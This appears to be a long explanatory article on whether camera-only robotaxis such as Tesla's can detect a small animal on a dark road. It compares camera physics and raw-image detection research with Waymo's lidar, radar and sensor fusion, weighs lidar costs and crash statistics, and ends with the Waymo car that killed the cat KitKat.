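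Tesla doesn't depend on public datasets. It can collect video from a large number of customers' cars, and some of that video must contain cats. But it may have few of the clips it needs most, those of kittens that neither the car nor the driver noticed, because nothing marks them as worth saving.

### The cost of braking for nothing

The simplest way to hit fewer kittens is to brake hard for every patch of road that might be an animal, but a driver behind may not stop in time, and passengers will not put up with repeated emergency stops for oil stains. The software's designers must therefore decide how many false alarms they will accept for each animal saved.

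False alarms already happen. In the Model Y manual, Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* says that cruise control may slow the car for vehicles or objects that aren't there. On the first day of the Robotaxi service in June 2025, a rider filmed what she called a rare moment of "phantom braking", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi's biggest challenge seems to be this one thing* (2025). Tesla cannot simply make the software more sensitive, because that could cause more false alarms.

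As a middle course, the car can ease off the accelerator when it detects something doubtful, watch for another half-second, and brake hard only if the shape turns out to be an animal. A false alarm then slows the car only a little. If there is an animal, the software has more images to combine, and the car needs less distance to stop because it has already slowed. It is not publicly known whether Tesla's network has learned to do this.

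### Musk's photon count

Musk replied that cameras "in the visible spectrum can see very well in the dark". Potter takes this as describing what the software might achieve under ideal conditions, not how the Austin cars perform now.

Musk had explained the idea more fully on an earnings call in 2025. In an ordinary camera, he said, an image signal processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture for people to look at. This processing makes a picture of the sun look washed out, but the readings still contain the scene. Tesla gives the readings directly to its neural network, an approach Musk called "direct photon count", according to Teslarati.

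An image signal processor discards information. It corrects the colours, adjusts the brightness, smooths out noise and usually stores the result in 256 levels of brightness per colour. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, 256 equal steps would each be 39 electrons wide. Processors normally use a curve that gives dark areas finer steps, and at the level of the brighter street in the example each step would be about 6 electrons wide. The kitten there differs from the road by 5 electrons, which is less than one step. Because noise scatters the readings across several steps, averaging over many pixels can recover much of the difference, but the processor's smoothing may remove the rest.

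Raw readings avoid this loss. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on detection from raw images, explains that they rise in direct proportion to the light that reached the sensor, have many more levels and keep the noise in its original form. That noise is predictable, so a network can learn how much variation to expect at each brightness. Raw images are harder to learn from in other ways. In low light, their values crowd into a narrow range near zero, and *SimROD* (2025) lists a shortage of training samples among other difficulties. Tesla chooses its own cameras and has a large fleet, so it is better placed than a university laboratory to gather raw night images.

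Raw data cannot make up for light that never reached the sensor. Even a sensor that registered every photon exactly, as the phrase "photon count" suggests, would be of limited help. With no read noise, the ratio on the dim street would rise from 2.3 to 3.2. If the sensor also had no colour filter and turned all 35 photons into electrons, the ratio would reach 5.9. At that level, the simple software described earlier, with its threshold of six, would still miss about half of the kittens in any one picture. The remaining uncertainty comes from the light itself. To reduce it, Tesla would need a larger lens, a longer exposure, brighter lamps or more pictures.

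AI may still extract a lot of information from the same photons. A good network combines images over time, can recognise a cat from behind, and can use the faint movement of a tail that a simple threshold would ignore. Musk's claim is plausible for streets with working lamps and for animals with moderate contrast. It is much weaker for a grey kitten on grey tarmac in the dark, which is the case he raised himself.

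Most of the public evidence for the claim concerns glare. On 9 May 2026, Musk posted two pictures side by side, one washed out by the sun and the other showing cars and lane markings clearly, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026). Glare is the opposite problem to darkness. In sunlight, the sensor receives plenty of photons from the road and the cars, and the difficulty is preserving their detail alongside the much brighter sun. Success with glare shows that Tesla's software handles a wide range of brightness, which is also useful at night when a headlight and a dark kerb appear in the same picture. It does not show that the cars can detect something from 10 electrons per pixel.

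In July 2025, Tesla gave a presentation on direct photon count to NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, and asked the agency to keep it confidential. The presentation included measurements from low-visibility situations and details of how the company tests its software, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). Tesla argued that publication would help its competitors. That may be true, but outsiders can see only two pictures of a sunny road and have no detection rates.

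### Tests of raw images in the dark

University researchers have published test results for detecting objects in the dark, though not for Tesla's cameras or for kittens. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors using processed pictures with detectors using raw data. The detectors were trained on 1,800 photographs and tested on another 430, all from LOD, a collection of dark photographs taken with a Canon camera that covers eight classes of object. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

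A standard detector scored 59.1 with processed pictures and 67.3 with the full-precision raw data and the same conventional processing steps. Guo and colleagues then replaced the fixed steps with adjustable ones and trained these together with the detector, which raised the score to 70.4. One part of their method corrects the colours, and another stretches the dark tones and compresses the bright ones, differently for each pixel.

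On these photographs, most of the gain came from keeping the raw precision, and a smaller part came from learning how to process it. This supports Musk's general point. But the gains were smaller on a second collection, called NOD, where the new method raised the score from 28.3 to 31.5 with a Sony camera and from 27.4 to 29.9 with a Nikon. Raw data with almost no processing did much worse on the Sony pictures, at 19.7. Raw numbers evidently help a network only after they have been stretched into a range it can use.

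They also tried a separate network that removes noise from dark raw photographs before detection. It reduced the noise, but the larger detector then scored 64.7 on LOD, below the 67.3 it scored with conventional processing. A night picture that looks impressive to a person, such as one a company might post online, is therefore poor evidence of how well software finds objects in it.

These results apply only partly to the kitten. Guo and colleagues shrank every image to 400 by 600 pixels. At that size, a kitten 20 pixels tall in a picture 2,900 pixels wide would be about 4 pixels tall, too small for us to learn much about it from this test. Canon's full-frame camera also has a much larger sensor than a car camera, so it collects more light.

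*RAWild* (2026) also covers driving scenes, using a dataset with a very wide range of brightness. It reports fewer missed objects in dark areas and tighter boxes around small or low-contrast objects, but these observations come from example pictures, and it gives no rate for small objects. For the very dark indoor scenes in LOD, it identifies the signal-to-noise ratio as the main bottleneck, which agrees with the calculation above.

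A separate experiment in *RAWild* gives a reason not to expect much from a larger network alone, though some reports expect one to solve the problem in version 15 of Tesla's software. *RAWild* tested how well networks of three sizes could label every pixel of a scene in low and normal light, scoring them by how far the labelled regions overlapped with the correct ones. With a simple raw input, the largest network scored 0.455 in normal light and 0.365 in low light, and the middle one scored 0.440 and 0.354. In low light, the largest network therefore scored only about 0.01 higher than the middle one, while moving from low to normal light raised each network's score by about eight times as much. The smallest network scored just 0.203 in low light, so size does matter up to a point. Tesla's networks differ greatly from these, and training on night video could change the result.

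Other researchers brighten the picture before detection. To train and test such methods, *DarkDriving* (2026) provides matching pictures of the same roads by day and night. Earlier collections mostly showed static scenes or imitated darkness with a shorter exposure. Researchers need matching pairs to check whether a brightened picture shows what was really there, because a network that has learned what roads usually look like may fill a dark patch with ordinary asphalt, erasing the kitten.

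There is less research on small hazards at night. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) concerns road defects such as potholes, which have low contrast like the kitten but don't move. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) proposes using synthetic raw images to test person detection at finely spaced light levels. A test of the same design with small animals would come close to showing the light level at which the software starts to miss them, which Musk's statement does not give.

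### Cameras that don't need a bright picture

Some of the difficulty is specific to ordinary cameras. An event camera records changes in the light reaching each pixel instead of complete pictures, which makes it fast and sensitive in dim scenes. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) uses recordings from an event camera and an ordinary camera that shared a lens path, with a half-silvered splitter sending half of the light to each. In about 70 percent of the test pictures, at least 95 percent of the pixels were close to black. In the paper's example, the ordinary picture shows almost nothing, while the event camera's data still outline the vehicles.

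Both cameras received the same light, so the ordinary picture lacked information that could have been recorded. This partly supports Musk, because a network working from raw readings might also have recovered some of that information. But this dataset covered people and vehicles, which are far larger than a kitten, and vehicles usually have lights.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm bodies emit, so a grey kitten and a white one look much alike, and both are visible without street lighting. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, state that thermal imaging outperforms both ordinary cameras and human sight at night and in fog. Their dataset of 4,000 paired pictures comes from Lynred, a company that makes infrared sensors and has an interest in that conclusion. In Texas, asphalt that has baked all day can still be about as warm as an animal after sunset, which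 makes the two harder for a thermal camera to tell apart. Musk's reply was about visible light only, so it does not address thermal cameras. Lidar would detect the kitten from its height above the road.

### The warnings in Tesla's manuals

Tesla is more cautious in its owner's manuals than Musk was in his reply. The Model Y manual's chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not always detect animals on the road or react to them appropriately. It calls visibility critical and says low light "can significantly degrade performance". Another chapter lists poorly lit roads at night among the conditions in which the self-driving features may not work as intended, and says cruise control is "particularly unlikely" to work as intended there.

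Tesla warns that dim roads limit what the cameras can see, a warning IT之家 also reports. Under both this warning and the calculation, the difficulty is in the cameras' view of the road, not in the car's decisions.

In its manual instructions for Summon, a feature that moves the parked car without a driver inside, Tesla also warns that the Model Y cannot detect obstacles lower than its bumper. This warning concerns manoeuvres at walking pace, where the main difficulty is what the cameras can see close to the car, so it does not apply to a kitten 25 metres away. It is relevant when a robotaxi pulls out from a kerb, because an animal may be sheltering under the car.

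Manufacturers write such warnings partly to protect themselves in court, so they list almost everything that could go wrong. Tesla's list includes sharp curves and faded lane markings, which its cars handle every day. The warnings contain no failure rates and concern software with a human driver as backup, so they don't show that a Robotaxi often misses animals. Whatever Musk meant by "very well", they still show that Tesla treats darkness as a real weakness of the same kind of camera system.

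### What slowing down would gain

A lower speed is the only remedy that needs neither a new sensor nor better software. The car can stop in about 10 metres at 20 miles per hour, compared with 25 metres at 35 miles per hour, and the kitten is much larger in the picture at 10 metres than at 25. The table repeats the calculation for the dim street, with 10 electrons per pixel, at the last moment when the car could still stop.

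| Speed | Stopping distance | Kitten's height in the picture | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 25 m | 20 pixels | 2.3 |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 26 pixels | 3.0 |
| 25 mph | 15 m | 35 pixels | 4.0 |
| 20 mph | 10 m | 50 pixels | 5.7 |

Slowing from 35 to 20 miles per hour raises the ratio about two and a half times, nearly as much as the ideal sensor that counts every photon. The headlights would raise it further, because they put about six times as much light on the animal at 10 metres as at 25. The kitten's ears also appear about 10 pixels tall instead of 4, which gives the software a better chance of telling the kitten from an oil stain. If the car still detects the kitten too late, it will be moving more slowly when it reaches the kitten, which will have had more time to run.

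Driving more slowly would lengthen the ride. Three miles without a stop take about five minutes at 35 miles per hour and nine at 20, and other drivers may lose patience with a slow taxi on an otherwise empty road. But the software could slow the car only on dim side streets and keep to normal speed under bright lamps, because a camera can measure how dark the road is even when it cannot detect a kitten there.

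## Waymo's lidar and radar, and the argument over whether they are needed

Waymo runs its robotaxis all night and equips them with lidar and radar as well as cameras. Its executives argue that a driverless car needs all three. Musk has argued since 2019 that the extra sensors are unnecessary, and more recently that they make a car less safe.

### Waymo's cars and sensors

Waymo's newest system, its sixth generation, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones. The sensors' views overlap all around the car and reach up to 500 metres by day and night, according to Waymo (2024). That range presumably applies to large objects in good conditions, so we can infer little from it about how far away the car would detect a cat.

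Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo (2026) says it was able to drop more than half of the cameras because each new one has 17 megapixels, enough to cover a wider view. If such a camera covered the same 50-degree view as the Tesla camera in the earlier calculation, a kitten 25 metres away would be about 37 pixels tall instead of 20. But with a lens of the same size, the extra pixels divide the same amount of light more finely, which helps to show the kitten's shape but does little to distinguish it from a road of the same grey.

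About 4,000 driverless Waymos operate day and night, according to Popa. Potter associates the whole fleet with the sixth-generation sensors, but Waymo only began driverless operation with them in February 2026. Waymo also lists 29 cameras on its Jaguar I-Pace cars, so the fleet probably includes more than one generation. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

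Waymo's fifth-generation vehicles used lidars around their edges to detect obstacles directly in front of them, where the bonnet blocks the view from the roof (Waymo, 2020). These lidars could detect an animal sitting just ahead of the bumper as the taxi pulls away from a kerb, but probably not one underneath the car.

### The same kitten in front of a lidar

Suppose a Waymo approaches the kitten from the previous calculation, which is 15 centimetres tall and 30 centimetres long and is standing side-on to the car. Waymo does not publish the spacing of its lidar beams, but 0.1 degrees horizontally and vertically is a reasonable assumption for a good long-range lidar.

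At 25 metres, lidar beams separated by 0.1 degrees are 4.4 centimetres apart. The kitten spans about 3.4 beams vertically and 6.9 horizontally, so each sweep puts about 24 points on it. At 60 metres the gap grows to 10.5 centimetres, and only about 4 points land on it. The table also gives the number for a kitten crouching to 8 centimetres.

| Distance | Gap between beams | Points on a standing kitten | Points on a crouching kitten |
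|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.7 cm | 148 | 79 |
| 25 m | 4.4 cm | 24 | 13 |
| 40 m | 7.0 cm | 9 | 5 |
| 60 m | 10.5 cm | 4 | 2 |
| 100 m | 17.5 cm | 1 or 2 | 1 at most |

These are averages, and they depend heavily on the assumed beam spacing. If the beams were 0.2 degrees apart, the lidar would record a quarter as many points from the kitten, or 6 at 25 metres and 1 at 60. At the original spacing, a kitten facing the car, only about 10 centimetres wide, would give 8 points at 25 metres. However, many lidars repeat the sweep about ten times a second, so the software can collect over 100 points from a side-on kitten in half a second.

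Twenty-four lidar points show the animal about as coarsely as a drawing on a grid seven squares wide. A camera has about 800 pixels on the same animal, but the lidar has the advantage because each point carries much more information about whether something is there.

If a beam from a lidar 2 metres above the ground hits the kitten 10 centimetres up its side, at 25 metres, the kitten shortens the measured distance by 1.3 metres, because the beam would otherwise have hit the road at 26.3 metres. If the lidar's distance readings are typically wrong by 3 centimetres, this difference is more than 40 times the error, from a single point. On the dim street, a single camera pixel differed from the road by about a ninth of the pixel's noise.

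That calculation doesn't depend on the colour of the kitten or the brightness of the street lamps. Darkness helps slightly, because sunlight includes some of the same infrared light the laser uses, which adds random variation to the readings by day.

A car travelling at 35 miles per hour has about 2.2 seconds longer to respond to an object 60 metres away than to one 25 metres away. Even four points could be useful at 60 metres if the software responded by easing off the accelerator and checking again.

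### Fur, low points and bad weather

A lidar needs some of its laser light to come back. The strength of the return is proportional to the fraction of light the surface reflects, and it falls with the square of the distance. Makers often quote a lidar's range for a target that reflects 10 percent of the light. If a lidar can just detect such a target at 200 metres, the return from the same target at 25 metres is 64 times as strong, so the lidar could still detect a kitten there that reflected as little as 0.16 percent. Very dark fur shortens the range at which a lidar first detects an animal, but it is unlikely to hide one at 25 metres.

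Points close to the ground are harder to interpret. The software has to decide which points come from the road and which from something on it, and roads have humps, potholes and kerbs. If it knows the height of the road only to within 5 centimetres, it cannot rely on the lowest row of points on the kitten. That leaves two or three rows on a standing kitten at 25 metres and about one on a crouching kitten. At 60 metres, a crouching kitten might fall between two rows of beams. A detailed map helps because it can record the shape of the road in advance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company uses high-definition maps as an extra input and considers them most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads.

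Fog weakens the laser light on the way out and again on the way back. When fog limits a person's view to about 100 metres, a return from 25 metres has roughly 14 percent of its normal strength, and one from 60 metres has less than 1 percent. Rain and snow usually absorb less light, but a single drop or flake can reflect a pulse and produce a false point, as can a cloud of dust. Four points from a kitten at 60 metres could easily be lost among these false points.

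Lidar data also gives the software little information about what an object is. A plastic bag, a fallen branch and a kitten may all return two dozen points, so the camera still has to help with recognition. A car that brakes hard for every bag has another form of the false-alarm problem. Lidar, which Lambert presented as the answer to Musk's problem, is good for noticing a grey object on a grey road, but the car must still judge whether the object is worth stopping for.

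Waymo has examples of lidar detecting small or hidden things. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has described a car that detected a pedestrian behind a city bus from lidar returns off the person's feet, according to *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov*, the summary of a 2026 talk. Feet under a bus are about as small and as low as a kitten. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, reports that another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, showed video at an August 2025 conference of two cases in which lidar had registered people about to enter the road when the cameras had not. The car avoided the person in both cases.

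These examples show that such detections happen, but Waymo picked them and had no reason to show cases in which a camera found something the lidar missed. Lidar also doesn't guarantee that a small animal survives, since a Waymo killed a San Francisco cat named KitKat in October 2025.

### What radar and thermal cameras add

Popa writes that cameras need light and contrast and that lidar and radar do not. This is only half true of radar, which doesn't need light but does need the kitten's echo to stand out from the echo of the road around it.

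An ordinary car radar can separate directions about 1 degree apart, which is 44 centimetres at 25 metres, so a kitten at that distance appears in the same patch of the radar picture as the asphalt around it. The kitten's echo is also weak, and the strength of a small target's echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If a kitten reflects a thousandth as much as a car, the radar must be 5.6 times closer to detect it, so a radar that detects a car at 200 metres would detect the kitten at about 36 metres at best.

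Lidar probably contributes much more than radar to finding a kitten, even though Waymo's imaging radar produces a finer picture than an ordinary one and tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in any light. Radar is best at measuring speed, but speed does little to distinguish a kitten from the road. A kitten standing still approaches the car at the same speed as the road does, and so does one crossing at right angles, apart from the motion of its legs. Radar would help most with an animal running along the lane, with a larger animal such as a dog or a deer, or in fog too thick for the other sensors to work.

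Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, equips its cars with thermal cameras as well as ordinary cameras, lidar and radar. A typical thermal sensor is 640 pixels wide. With a 50-degree field of view, a kitten 25 metres away would appear about 4 pixels high and 9 pixels long. If the kitten's fur is 8 degrees Celsius warmer than the road and the sensor's noise is 0.05 degrees, the temperature difference is 160 times the noise in each of those pixels. The difference is smaller when the asphalt is still hot from the day.

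A thermal camera doesn't measure distance, but it could help distinguish an animal from a plastic bag, because a bag has no body heat. Lidar can detect something sticking up from the road, and the thermal camera can then indicate whether it is alive. Waymo's published sensor lists include no thermal cameras.

### Musk's case against lidar

At a Tesla event in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was doomed. He objected to the cost, calling lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary", and compared them to a collection of appendixes, according to Miller.

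Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, made the technical argument against lidar at the same event. He said that everyone in the audience had driven there using their eyes and brain, without lasers, on roads designed for human sight. He called lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress" because it lets developers detect obstacles without teaching the software to understand what it sees. He argued that they will need that understanding later anyway.

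In 2022, according to Popa, Musk expressed the same idea by calling lidar a seductive local maximum. The phrase comes from optimisation, where a search that only moves uphill can stop at the top of a small hill and never reach a higher one. Applied to driving, it means that lidar gives fast early results but leads a company into a design that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

In August 2025, Musk went further and claimed that lidar and radar reduce safety because of what he called sensor contention. If the lidar indicates an obstacle and the camera does not, the car has to choose which reading to use, and it may choose wrongly. This claim is much stronger than his 2019 one because it implies that the sensors would be worth removing even if they were free.

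The comparison with human eyes is the best of these arguments, but it shows only that human eyes and a human brain are enough to drive about as well as people do. Eight car cameras and a particular neural network may not be enough. Miller notes that the eye also has separate cells for low light. And people run over cats at night, so a system that only matched them would leave the grey kitten in danger.

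Cameras have some advantages over human eyes, and Waymo agrees with Musk on this despite the dispute. It advertises cameras that can pick up detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into them. Waymo considers its cameras better than human sight but also uses lidar.

Musk has a stake in whether lidar is needed. Tesla has sold millions of cars without it, many to people who expected their cars to drive themselves one day. If he conceded that lidar is necessary, he would be admitting that those cars cannot drive themselves.

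### What the software does when sensors disagree

Sensor fusion software can weight each reading by how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions, so the car does not have to pick one sensor and ignore the rest.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the patches of road the software examines contains an animal, so the odds are about 1 to 1,000. The lidar reports an object on 90 percent of the patches with an animal and on one in 10,000 of the empty ones. On one patch, the lidar reports an object and the camera does not. The lidar's report alone multiplies the odds by 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000, to 9 to 1 in favour of an animal.

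On a dim street, the camera misses 80 percent of such animals, so a lack of detection is weak evidence that none is there. It multiplies the odds of an animal by about 0.8, to 7.2 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent, and the car should brake. In daylight, the camera misses only 1 percent of animals, so a lack of detection multiplies the odds by 0.01 and the probability falls to 8 percent. The lidar has probably picked up a puff of steam or a leaf, and the car can ease off the accelerator and look again. The sensors disagree in the same way in both cases, but the right response depends on how reliable the camera is in those conditions.

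This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. In heavy rain, both sensors get worse, and a program that didn't allow for this would be overconfident. Musk's objection has some merit here, because a sensor with frequent false alarms can make a car less safe if the software misjudges how often they happen. Ordinary car radar is a plausible example, since an overhead sign or a metal bridge can produce an echo like that of a stopped car. Tesla may have been right to remove the coarse radar it was using in 2021, but that would not show that a good lidar does harm.

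A camera-only car can also get conflicting readings. Tesla's cameras have overlapping views, and one may have glare or dirt on it while its neighbour does not. In general, a second sensor is valuable only because its readings sometimes differ from the first's. If the lidar's readings always matched the camera's, it would never detect a kitten that the camera had missed.

Dolgov described Waymo's method on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026. Neural networks called encoders turn readings from all three kinds of sensor into a shared internal description of the scene, which a decoder uses to work out how to drive. Because the readings are combined this way, the system doesn't have to reconcile separate conclusions from each sensor. During training, the network learns how much weight to give each kind of reading in the dark, in rain or in glare. Waymo says a separate onboard safety system then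 checks every path the software proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

A learned weighting depends on its training examples, and few of them will contain a kitten at night in the rain. It is also hard to inspect, and Miller makes the same complaint about Tesla's network.

Waymo's statements about redundancy are not entirely consistent either. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Dolgov as saying the sensors are "not backups to each other", because combining them gives a far better view than any one alone. Two years earlier, Waymo had promoted its overlapping sensors as providing "safe backup functions". TechRadar reports that Dolgov also described a car that drove back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and covered a camera, so lidar and radar evidently served as backups that day. The two descriptions are compatible if the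 sensors normally work together and the others can compensate for a while when one fails.

### Dolgov's reply

Dolgov answered Musk's comparison with human eyes in a talk to the start-up investor Y Combinator in the summer of 2026. He accepted that people prove driving by sight is possible. He called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants to roughly match human performance or build a driver-assistance product. But for a car that must drive unsupervised and be far safer than a person, he said weak sensing "leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early", according to the transcript in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

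Potter quotes Dolgov as saying "camera vision setups", which is narrower than the transcript's "weak sensing". CleanTechnica paraphrases him as claiming that Tesla's system will never be as good as Waymo's. In context he clearly meant camera-only cars, but he didn't name a level at which their safety stops improving, and he didn't rule out that they could become as safe as a human driver.

Dolgov and Musk each believe that the other's approach makes quick progress and then gets stuck, which Musk calls a local maximum. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that a camera-only system is very easy to start with. He said a developer can take an existing AI model that handles pictures and text and retrain it to produce a path for the car instead of words, and it will drive "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. He considered that orders of magnitude short of what a driverless service needs.

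Waymo has tried camera-only driving itself with EMMA, a research model that turns camera images into driving commands without lidar or radar. According to Mathews, Waymo listed the missing sensors among the obstacles to using EMMA on its own. But EMMA could also process only a few image frames at a time and needed a lot of computing power, so the lack of lidar does not explain all of its shortcomings. Tesla built its network for its own cars, and that network does not necessarily share them.

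Neither Dolgov nor Musk has published a curve of serious errors per mile over time. To test Dolgov's claim, an outsider would need several years of Tesla's error rates, to find the point at which more data and larger networks stopped reducing them. Testing Musk's claim would require the same data from Waymo. Dolgov also has a commercial interest in his position. Waymo has spent well over a decade on a design with lidar, and it would benefit if riders came to distrust cars without it or if legislators required extra sensors, as a bill in New Jersey would.

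### The price of a lidar

Musk was right when he called lidar expensive in 2019. According to Miller, a Waymo may then have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. The winner of a 2007 race for driverless cars in a mock city had carried sensors worth over $250,000.

Lidar prices have since fallen a long way. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, puts the cost at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according to Potter. Rivian competes with Tesla and has reasons to advertise cheap lidar. Waymo also says prices have fallen a lot over the past five years as lidar has spread to ordinary cars, but it does not disclose what its own units cost. A long-range lidar for a robotaxi probably costs more than the one in a family car.

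The 2019 argument about price is now much weaker for a taxi company, because a taxi spreads this cost over many miles. If a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year for five years, equipment worth $100,000 adds 40 cents to the cost of each mile, which could decide whether the business makes money. Four lidars would add less than a cent per mile at $500 each, or 4 cents at $2,500 each. According to Hubbard, Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. That almost doubles the cost per paid mile, but even the $2,500 lidars would add less than 8 cents.

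The price of lidar still matters to a company that sells cars. Putting a $500 lidar on each of a million customers' cars costs $500 million, and most of those cars will never carry a paying passenger. Tesla wanted cheap sensors on every car partly to collect data. According to Miller, by 2019 Tesla had data from over a billion miles driven by cars with its Autopilot software, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. More cars would bring more data, which would improve the software and sell more cars.

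This plan has given Tesla a huge collection of video, but Waymo's driverless fleet, which uses the expensive sensors, is still many times the size of Tesla's.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 21 million in Austin. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, than human drivers would have over the same distance.

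Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. That group includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its own cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The result shows whether streets are safer with Waymo's cars than with the usual mix of drivers, but not how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

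An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes by driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often did not report theirs. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

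The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on few crashes because Waymo had only just begun driving there. In Waymo's own later data, its injury crash rate in Austin was 84 percent lower than the human rate.

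The study also comes closest to a night comparison. In it, 26 of Waymo's 64 crashes (41 percent) happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars might be worse at night, or they might drive more at night than most people do. Their crash rate would be the same by day and night if they drove 41 percent of their miles in the dark, but about twice as high at night if they drove only 25 percent in the dark. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by lighting and warn against treating the percentages as a measure of risk. The sample is also small, so the true share of Waymo's crashes that happen in the dark could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 53 percent.

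Waymo cannot adjust its own comparison for time of day either, because the figures for human mileage are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives a larger share of its miles then than human drivers do, the comparison probably makes it look slightly worse than it is.

Empty cars have the opposite effect on the injury figures, because there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved empty Waymos. Empty cars don't explain the reduction in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

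None of these measures counts animals. When a robotaxi runs over a kitten, no person is hurt and no airbag inflates, and few drivers would report such a collision to the police. Waymo's injury rate therefore doesn't show how often its cars hit cats.

### Why the crash rates do not isolate lidar

In a post about its lessons from 200 million miles, Waymo concludes that cameras "aren't enough". But its cars drove all of those miles with lidar and radar, so the record can show that the whole system works well, not how it would have done without those two sensors.

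The comparison with human drivers doesn't show whether lidar and radar are needed, because Waymo's cars differ from people in many other ways. They don't drink or get tired. They have views in all directions, detailed maps and a second system that checks their plans. They also stay on roads that Waymo has mapped, a limit that analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026). Each of these differences must account for some of the 82 percent reduction, and a computer with good cameras but no lidar or radar might achieve much of it.

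Cruise's experience shows that lidar alone is not enough. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used lidar and radar, and it shut down its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

A comparison between Waymo and Tesla would be more useful, but Tesla does not publish the mileage needed to make one. Even the 380,000 miles without a major incident that Tesla reported by July 2026 are too few. At the human rate for Austin in Waymo's data, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, drivers would average about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore have a 29 percent chance of having none. If Tesla's rate did turn out higher than Waymo's, lidar might not be the reason, because the two fleets also differ in their software, maps and streets. Thirumalai accepted in 2025 that nobody could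 yet compare the two companies' systems statistically, and he declined to say directly whether he considered camera-only cars safe.

For Musk's kitten, physics provides clearer evidence in favour of lidar than any crash record does. On a dry night, a lidar should easily detect a kitten-sized object 25 metres away in conditions where a camera struggles. A camera-only car could still be as safe as an ordinary driver, which is a lower standard, and Dolgov thinks cameras might meet it. Musk's claim that lidar makes cars less safe has the weakest support. He has offered no data for it, and the largest driverless fleet in the United States uses lidar and crashes less than human drivers do.

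A direct test would keep the cars, streets and training data the same and change only the sensors. Waymo has apparently done something like this. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that, while training its models, Waymo found they perceived the road far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. The company's post does not quantify the difference or separate night from day. The result also depends on how Waymo removed the sensors. If engineers switch off the lidar in a system that has learned to rely on it, the system will do badly, but that is weak evidence of how a network trained from the start on cameras alone would perform. A fair test would train a camera-only network and a three-sensor network separately, run them on the same recorded night drives, and count how many small animals each one detected before the car's last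 chance to stop.

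## Animals that robotaxis have struck

The best-known animal that a robotaxi has killed is KitKat, a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market, a liquor store in San Francisco's Mission District. The car was a Waymo with lidar, radar and cameras. KitKat was already under its front corner while it stood at the kerb, rather than far ahead of it on a dark road.

### The death of KitKat

Waymo gave its fullest account in its crash report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) copies from the official data. At 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a driverless Jaguar I-Pace was waiting on 16th Street while its passengers got in. KitKat came off the pavement and sat in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for him. He moved farther under the car, she stepped back onto the pavement, and the car drove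 off. Its right rear tyre hit him at 5 miles per hour.

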